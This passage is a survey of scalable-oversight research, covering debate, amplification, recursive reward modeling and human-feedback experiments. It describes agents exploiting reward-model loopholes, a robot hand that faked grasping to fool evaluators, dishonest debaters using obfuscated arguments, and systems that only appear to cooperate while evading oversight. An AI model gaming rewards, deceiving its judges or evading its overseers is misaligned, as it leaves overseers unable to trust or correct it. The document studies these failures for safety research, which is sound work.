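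This result assumes that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and that the agents have unlimited computing power and play optimally. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and he might have to count the primes himself to find out. The agents must also be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and his co-authors called the argument an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The argument shows that a weak judge need not limit what agents can learn, if the judge is reliable and the agents are nearly perfect. The judge must also reward what is true and useful over what is pleasant to hear. For questions too hard to settle, Irving and his co-authors wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends doing so.

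Later work relaxed one of these conditions. In the original scheme, an honest agent might need to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many.

### Recursive reward modeling

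DeepMind's proposal, by Leike, Krueger, Everitt, Martic, Maini and Legg, followed in November 2018. It extended the method of the joint 2017 paper under the name reward modeling. One of its two assumptions was that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues pointed out that most people can learn other people's intentions, and that machine learning had worked well on concepts nobody can define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

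The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and his co-authors argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than devising one.

The recursion is for outcomes that people can't evaluate without help. The user trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task simple enough to judge alone. $A_1$ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which can later help with $A_3$, and so on. Leike and his colleagues imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, assess the prose and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people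 could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modeling.

For the transit system, the agent in training would produce a complete design. One assistant might estimate its cost, another might forecast delays, and a third might search for groups of riders it would strand. The user reads their reports and scores the design, without having to explain how to design a transit system. The reward model learns from the scores, and the agent learns to produce designs that the reward model rates highly.

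Leike and his co-authors described the proposal as a research direction, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They identified five challenges and ten possible remedies, many of which apply to more than one challenge.

| Challenge | Why it arises | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can afford to label only so many examples | Learn from existing films and writing; take feedback in ordinary language; give feedback on details and on the whole separately |
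| Feedback distribution | The reward model meets situations unlike those it learned from | Keep collecting feedback while the agent trains; choose models whose built-in tendencies generalize well |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds loopholes in the reward model | Train other agents to find the loopholes first |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Give feedback on imagined events; let the agent plan with a model of the world; block dangerous actions outright |
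| Reward-result gap | The agent fails to learn what a correct reward model teaches | Estimate uncertainty, so that the agent can defer to a person or act cautiously |

Leike and his co-authors estimated that annotating all the feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. They preferred blocking a dangerous action to penalizing it, because an agent might accept a large penalty to get a larger reward later. But a person has to know which actions to block, and may need assistants for that too. They thought loopholes in the reward model were possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

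### Where the methods coincide and differ

The three proposals are closely related. Leike and his co-authors described theirs as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. Christiano and Irving gave them detailed feedback. Irving and his co-authors called debate and amplification approximately equivalent because each matches a definition of the complexity class PSPACE. The class can be defined as the problems that a game of polynomial length can settle, as in debate, or as the problems that a computer can solve by splitting them to a polynomial depth, as in amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* connects debate and amplification to "factored cognition", a project of the research organisation Ought in which a person breaks a difficult task into manageable pieces.

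| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Splits questions and combines answers | Judges a short exchange | Scores a finished result |
| How AI systems help | They answer the subquestions | They expose each other's errors | They report on aspects of the result |
| How the system learns | It imitates the assisted expert | It tries to win | It tries to score highly on a reward model |
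| Main assumption | An assisted expert does better than the system alone | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one | Evaluating is easier than doing |

The proposals differ most in who has to notice a problem. If the budget for the tram network leaves out a tunnel, amplification catches the omission only if the expert, or a copy of $X$ further down the tree, asks about it. In a debate, the opposing agent wins by pointing it out. Recursive reward modeling catches it only if the user has assigned an assistant to check the budget. Debate therefore has an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick the right one. A debate about the best vacation can take just two statements, even with thousands of possible destinations, if the judge can compare any pair. Amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. Irving and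 his co-authors noted that amplification could gain the same advantage if the system that asks the questions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

The agents' incentives also differ. A debater has to defend the answer it gave at the start, while each copy of $X$ in amplification only answers its own subquestion. Recursive reward modeling leaves the agent free to reach a good result by methods no person would use. Leike and his co-authors expected systems that imitate an expert's reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but thought they might not compete economically with systems trained on results.

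### Whether errors build up

All three methods train or judge one system with the help of others, so a mistake at one level can affect the next. If a conclusion requires 100 correct subanswers, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being correct, the conclusion is sound only about 37 percent of the time.

Leike and his co-authors called this an important open question. They suggested using several agents in place of one, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argued that if the errors at each level stayed within a bound, one could show that every agent in the series was aligned by an argument like mathematical induction, since the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. They did not show how to establish such a bound.

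In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), a researcher at MIRI, made a related objection to amplification. He accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, but asked how quickly this guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent and otherwise identical would probably be safe, but a system that merely seemed human to human examiners would offer no protection against anything they couldn't detect. Amplification then imitates teams of imitations.

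Christiano replied, in comments published with the essay, that he neither expected perfect imitation nor relied on it. He wanted a process in which imperfect copies would make plenty of ordinary mistakes without working towards harmful ends. This answers part of the objection, since a copy that adds up costs badly is less dangerous than one that deceives its supervisor. But the proposal still needs a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

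### Whether every question can be split

Yudkowsky's main objection was that combining good parts does not guarantee a good whole. He pictured amplification as a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the full picture. Suppose these workers start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and their task is to invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires a real grasp of calculus. As he saw it, they would either never succeed or succeed by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands. In the second case, their good intentions would have no effect on what the program does.

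Christiano agreed that aligned parts can make up a misaligned system, but he wanted to start with weak agents that were not pursuing harmful ends, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing such ends, and repeat the process. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break down intellectual work, and proposed running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. This makes the dispute testable, but the reply doesn't explain how to combine agents safely, which is what Yudkowsky had asked. And although a 10 percent improvement is enough for training, there may be tasks where splitting the work brings no improvement at all.

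Recursive reward modeling depends less on dividing up the task, because only the evaluation has to be divided, and a reader can judge a novel without being able to write one. But the evaluation has to cover every aspect of the result. If no assistant checks one aspect, the agent may change it in any way that raises its score on the others. Leike and his co-authors suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions. Even a complete list might miss how the parts fit together. For example, a novel could have sound grammar, lively characters and a clear plot, but an ending that the opening chapters don't set up.

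Debate has trouble with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since each exchange follows only one line of argument. Irving and his co-authors proposed that one agent summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly where the pieces of evidence can be added together, but were unsure about other cases.

### Whether judges can be misled

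People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have no effective reply. Irving and his co-authors suggested using several judges, giving more weight to people who reason well in tests, training judges, and identifying subjects that nobody judges reliably. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the same objection in its title. Irving and his co-authors also responded to the complaint that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous. They replied that the obvious alternative, rewarding both agents for seeming honest, is worse because the agents could agree on the same lie.

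In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", a further difficulty that better judges would not remove. They had come across such arguments in debates between people. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians knew to have prime factors without knowing what they were. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number $N$ and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. If the argument is split into smaller ranges, almost every range the judge checks really will contain no factor.

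The honest debater can prove that factors exist, but that proof also has many steps, and one bad step would invalidate it. The dishonest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as the honest one did. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which every step examined looks sound. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They believed that less recognisable versions would defeat one, and that the problem also limited amplification.

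This undermines the theoretical case for debate, in which Bob had to know which half of the primes Alice had miscounted. An agent with unlimited computing power always knows where the error is, but a real one may not. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust them only on problems in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may also use random numbers. MA is widely believed to be far smaller than PSPACE.

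A dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument with little effort, while an honest opponent may have to solve a far harder problem to expose it. Researchers have since looked for debate rules that prevent this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published work on prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol designed to do so.

### Whether a system only appears to cooperate

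The remaining objection, made by Yudkowsky, is that a program able to imitate a person accurately would have to be extremely capable, probably more so than the person. Amplification would then rely on faithful imitation by a powerful system that nobody had yet aligned. Checking the system's output might not be enough. He gave the example of asking it for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can confirm that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

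Christiano proposed that a stronger overseer, such as an expert with several AI assistants, examine each new system with some access to its reasoning. He also proposed using separate techniques to search for situations in which the system might behave badly, or to show that there were none. He had earlier considered training many systems and discarding those whose predictions proved unfaithful, but had become pessimistic about that and more hopeful about verification and transparency. He conceded that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either close oversight or reliable behaviour proved impossible.

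A later scheme, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), makes this kind of checking part of the procedure. It combines amplification with intermittent oversight, in which a person assisted by the current model inspects that model each time its training target changes. These inspections give the overseer more chances to catch a deceptive system, but only if the overseer's tools can reveal deception and the assisting model reports it.

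Debate relies on the opponent to expose a hidden plan. If Alice tries to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, Bob can win by saying so, and short statements give her little room to manipulate. Irving and his co-authors admitted that this offers no protection if the first successful manipulation sets a misaligned system free, and said that debate would need other safety methods alongside it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debating, success at debating must imply that it is mostly honest, it must not become much less honest once deployed, and the setting must tolerate some errors. Buhl also listed research problems that must be solved before anyone could make that case convincingly.

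Yudkowsky thought that amplification did not work as it stood, but he admired the attempt and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought the difficulties were legitimate but that most of them would also affect any rival approach. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach was doomed. By autumn 2020 the disagreement had not narrowed much. In the discussion under the recruitment notice, the team reported that Yudkowsky thought they were moving the most important difficulties into the part of the plan that was still vague.

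## Experiments with human feedback, 2017–2020

Debate and recursive reward modeling both need a way to turn human judgements into a training signal. OpenAI and DeepMind had built one together by June 2017, before either proposal appeared. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using only people's choices between pairs of short video clips, with no reward function provided (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). By 2020 OpenAI was using much the same method on language models with billions of weights.

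### How the method works

Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. People therefore judge only a small sample of clips, and the reward model rates everything the agent does. Three processes run at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts.
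2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. To get numbers out of comparisons, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Let $\hat r(o,a)$ be the predicted reward for taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the sums of these predictions over clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

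$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

If the sums are 2 and 1, this gives $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73 percent. Sums of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

People also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of those would favour the first clip, so the prediction becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or about 71 percent. The prediction can never exceed 95 percent, which limits the damage one careless answer can do.

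Training then minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \Big( m_i \log p_i + (1 - m_i)\log (1 - p_i) \Big)$$

where the sum runs over all the recorded comparisons, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip in comparison $i$, with the allowance for random answers included. The person's answer is $m_i$, which is 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and one half for a tie. In the example, a choice of the first clip adds 0.35 to the loss and a choice of the second adds 1.23, so an answer that the reward model did not predict pulls harder on its weights.

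### Robots, video games and a backflip

To find out whether this worked, the researchers used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had scores, and hid the scores from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that a game had ended, since an agent could learn from either. They gave contractors a short description of each task and told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For Atari, the contractors also had to play the game for five minutes first. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score.

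On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful to learn early.

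Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents improved on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human feedback did better than the same algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes one. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), listed Q\*bert and Breakout as games where the system failed to work at all.

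Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1 percent. They estimated that a day's training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

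The method is meant for tasks that have no score, and the backflip was the main demonstration. Using 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the researchers trained a simulated robot called Hopper to flip, land upright and repeat. The agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and got a less elegant flip. They trained another robot to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. These results are weaker evidence than those from the scored tasks, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the only measure of success was how the videos looked.

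They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Single frames were much less informative than clips. Learning from comparisons beat learning from exact scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. The system normally trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

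When people gave all their feedback at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever. The reward model had learned only from the play of an untrained agent, so it had no basis for scoring a long rally. Christiano and his co-authors concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

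### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

Comparisons are of little use when an agent's random early moves give people almost nothing to choose between, as happens in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands a lot of exploration. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by having the agent imitate recordings of an expert player before the comparisons began. Four of the six authors worked at DeepMind, and the other two, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI.

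They tested the combination on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, most of them made by a program with access to the game's score. It beat pure imitation in seven games. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The agents also outplayed the human expert at Pong and Enduro, although the expert had lost the recorded Pong games by eight points on average.

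Ibarz and his co-authors then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not make learning significantly easier in any game, though a finished reward model should have helped, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward models. Some of these loopholes arose because the models were roughly right over long stretches of play but imprecise from moment to moment, and an agent could exploit the difference.

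While feedback continued, a loophole appeared in the clips as soon as the agent began to use it often, and evaluators could mark it down in the next comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily even with live feedback. This was encouraging for the method, but correcting a loophole relied on the bad behaviour looking bad in a clip of under two seconds.

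Feedback from people worked less well than feedback from the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of this was due to carelessness, since 5 to 10 percent of people's answers were mistakes. The rest came from sensible preferences that did not match the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

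### From games to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text. They said the change mattered for safety because amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and AI systems to talk to each other. They used a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Labellers read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries, and the reward model learned from these choices.

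Text needed an extra safeguard, because a policy can drift into strings of words that no person would write but that the reward model happens to rate highly. The researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ the output and $r$ the reward model's score. The probability of that output is $\rho(y|x)$ under the original language model and $\pi(y|x)$ under the one in training, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for the difference between them. For news summaries $\beta$ was 0.1. If training had made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty would be $0.1 \times \log 100$, or about 0.46, roughly half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores. In a test without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

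Teaching a model a simple style took few comparisons. When a model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerful text and 86 percent of the time for vivid description. Training on 20,000 brought no clear improvement.

Summaries took 60,000 comparisons for each of two collections, one of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and one of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The trained models mostly copied. Whole sentences came straight from the source 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. The copying was selective, in that the models usually skipped a greeting or other empty opening. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) sets the copying beside the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per collection:

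| Model | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on human feedback | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often got the facts wrong, and copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Accuracy can't fully explain the labellers' preference, because they also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, by 96 to 4 percent for Reddit and 84 to 16 percent for news. The researchers disagreed with these choices and suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast had looked for copied sentences and chosen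 those. When picking the best of four, two researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent agreement. Reinforcement learning had produced the kind of summaries the labellers rewarded, rather than the kind the researchers wanted.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, which kept the output fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's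 Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, so that any labeller could stop a run that was going wrong.

### Better labels and larger models

OpenAI's Reflection team returned to summarization the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The team used larger models, built like GPT-3, but many of its changes were to how it managed labellers. In 2019 labels had to come back within about half an hour, while the model was still training, which made bad work hard to catch. The team now collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. It gave labellers paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post or compared the summaries, which exposed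 ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

When choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

The team measured each model by how often people preferred its summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, won 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the human-written summaries. A larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion weights, did better still, partly because its summaries were longer, but people preferred it about 65 percent of the time even after adjusting for length. It also summarized news articles well, though it had trained only on Reddit posts, about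 two thirds of them on relationships.

The comparison between 61 and 43 percent does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also learned from different data. The imitating models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models drew on thousands of hours of paid, supervised judgement. A fairer test would have paid people to spend the same hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, which Stiennon and his co-authors acknowledged but said would have been too expensive. Their result therefore shows that feedback can take a model well past the quality of its examples, but it does not show that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

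Training also no longer cost just $60 a run. Fine-tuning the larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, spread over many processors. But the human input was still tiny compared with the 200 to 300 billion tokens of text used to pretrain the models. OpenAI later used the same basic procedure to build InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions.

The team also tested the reward model on its own. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time. The model also did little better than chance at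 scoring a post's title above the same title written twice, which is a worse summary.

### Optimizing a reward model too hard

Small faults like these matter more as a policy optimizes harder against the reward model. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different penalty $\beta$, and asked people to judge the summaries. They measured how far each policy had moved from the starting model by its KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the summaries the policy writes.

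As the policy moved away from its starting point, people at first liked its summaries more. Their approval then levelled off and fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, higher predicted reward went with summaries that people liked less. This is over-optimization, an instance of Goodhart's law. The reward model had learned from a narrow range of ordinary summaries, so its scores were unreliable for text unlike them.

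The team's smaller final model had moved 18 units from its starting point, and the larger had moved 14. A typical summary from the larger model had therefore become about a million times as likely as before, since $e^{14}$ is 1.2 million. At around 250 units, the policy wrote nearly every summary to one bizarre template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, a reasonable compromise is mentioned, and the text ends in abuse and "pls halp". These summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

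Distance from the starting model does not alone determine when quality falls. The team also tried a method without reinforcement learning, in which they generated $N$ summaries with the starting model, scored them all, and kept the best. The KL divergence of this method is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.2 for 64 summaries. At the same average predicted reward, people found the results about as good as those of reinforcement learning, which had moved much further. The team also used this method to compare the reward model with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Optimizing for ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower quality. The learned reward model was therefore a better target than ROUGE, but optimizing for it also stopped helping eventually, and the researchers could find that point only by collecting more human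 judgments.

### When the judges are wrong

More human feedback helps only if the evaluators can see what is wrong. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and more of the same feedback would have reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

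The researchers could make that repair because they knew where the hand really was. They could also tell that the 2019 summaries were copied by comparing them with the articles. In both cases, someone who could judge the result better than the labeller noticed the problem. Neither the labeller nor the researcher can tell which of the transit designs in the previous section is better, so nobody could notice a similar problem there.

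In 2019 the OpenAI team thought its labellers were wrong to prefer the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. New labellers in 2020 had the same preference, so the researchers went through a sample of 143 comparisons and looked closely at the 20 where it was strongest. This time they largely agreed with the labellers. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because they had been written for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten included information that was not in the article.

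People can settle a disagreement of this kind because the article is short enough to read. The Reddit posts were even shorter, at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. In experiments from backflips to summaries, people could nearly always check the work in seconds or minutes, and under those conditions a modest number of comparisons steered even large models well. The experiments did not test the harder case that had motivated debate and amplification, in which even careful people judge badly. Stiennon and colleagues said they most wanted to work on that problem next and suggested training AI systems to help with the judging, and the team was soon working on summaries of whole books.

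## Tests of scalable oversight

In a test of an oversight method, the judge must not know the right answer, or the method has nothing to add, but the researchers must know it so they can tell whether the method worked. OpenAI's safety researchers began with puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, then moved on to people arguing about physics, and later to summaries of books that the people giving feedback had not read.

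### Amplification on puzzles

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule $\sigma$ gives each of 64 items a successor, and the system has to say where an item leads after up to 63 steps. In another, it has to find the distance between two points in a network. For the first puzzle, the hand-written program that stood in for the human expert split questions using the identity

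$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

To find where 12 steps lead, the program queries the system for where 6 steps lead, and then for where 6 more lead from there. It can look up single steps, so it can answer questions about 2 or 3 steps without the system. Once the system has learned those answers, the program can use them to answer questions about 4 to 7 steps, and so on up to 63.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, on tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used no correct answers and only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle. It still solved all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice as much computation per question. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because every answer relied on several answers from the level below.

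The training was a real success, because a system that learns from its own earlier answers might never have got started or might have drifted into nonsense. But the puzzles made it easier. In the network puzzle, the program could check whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and reject it if not. An expert comparing two transit designs has few such easy checks.

### Debate over a hidden digit

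Irving and colleagues tested debate the same year on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. The judge then decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins if the liar can change its story | Honest debater wins if the liar must commit to one digit |
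|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance accounted for most of the benefit with 4 pixels and about half of it with 6. Without that commitment, the liar can change its plan after seeing which pixels the honest debater reveals, and it wins if the judge ends up believing any wrong digit. For the last column, the researchers tested all nine possible lies for each image and gave the honest debater the win only if it beat every one.

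A search program, rather than trained networks, played the debaters, choosing each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations and consulting the judge directly. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty wins when both sides play nearly as well as possible, but not whether training would produce such players. Many of the successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. They probably succeeded because the rules allowed only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

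Irving and his co-authors wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Much of the later disagreement about debate concerns whether results obtained this way also hold when the debaters' advantage is greater ability rather than extra information.

### People in place of machines

Experiments with a neural network that processes pixels can't show whether people fall for bad arguments, and the language models of early 2019 were far from able to hold a real debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge instead of waiting for better models, which would make the question one for social science. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they said that the company was hiring full-time social scientists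 for this work.

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who was willing to be corrected could become less biased by listening to a debate, while a judge who enjoyed hearing a prejudice confirmed would reward whichever debater confirmed it best. Debate might therefore work above some threshold of judging ability and do harm below it, and nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on. They hoped that some people would turn out to be "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who had outperformed many professionals in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project.

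Such experiments are easy to get wrong. In an informal game, two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge. The honest player usually won. But the judge could have made the game a poor test of debate between machines by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people struggle to invent details that quickly and a machine might not. Irving and Askell also tried a debate between experts in theoretical computer science. The layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the mistake. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

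*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the larger series of human debates that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most 10 minutes.

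Free-form debates were far less reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The team responded with a stricter format. The debaters choose one disputed claim and argue only about that, then choose a disputed part of it, and repeat this until the judge has a single narrow point to decide.

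This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was challenged, and the honest side struggled to explain the trick in 250 characters per argument.

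Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since and so can't adjust its answer to fit. This is easy with AI systems, because developers can save a copy, but with people the team had to improvise, for instance by replaying the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

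### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

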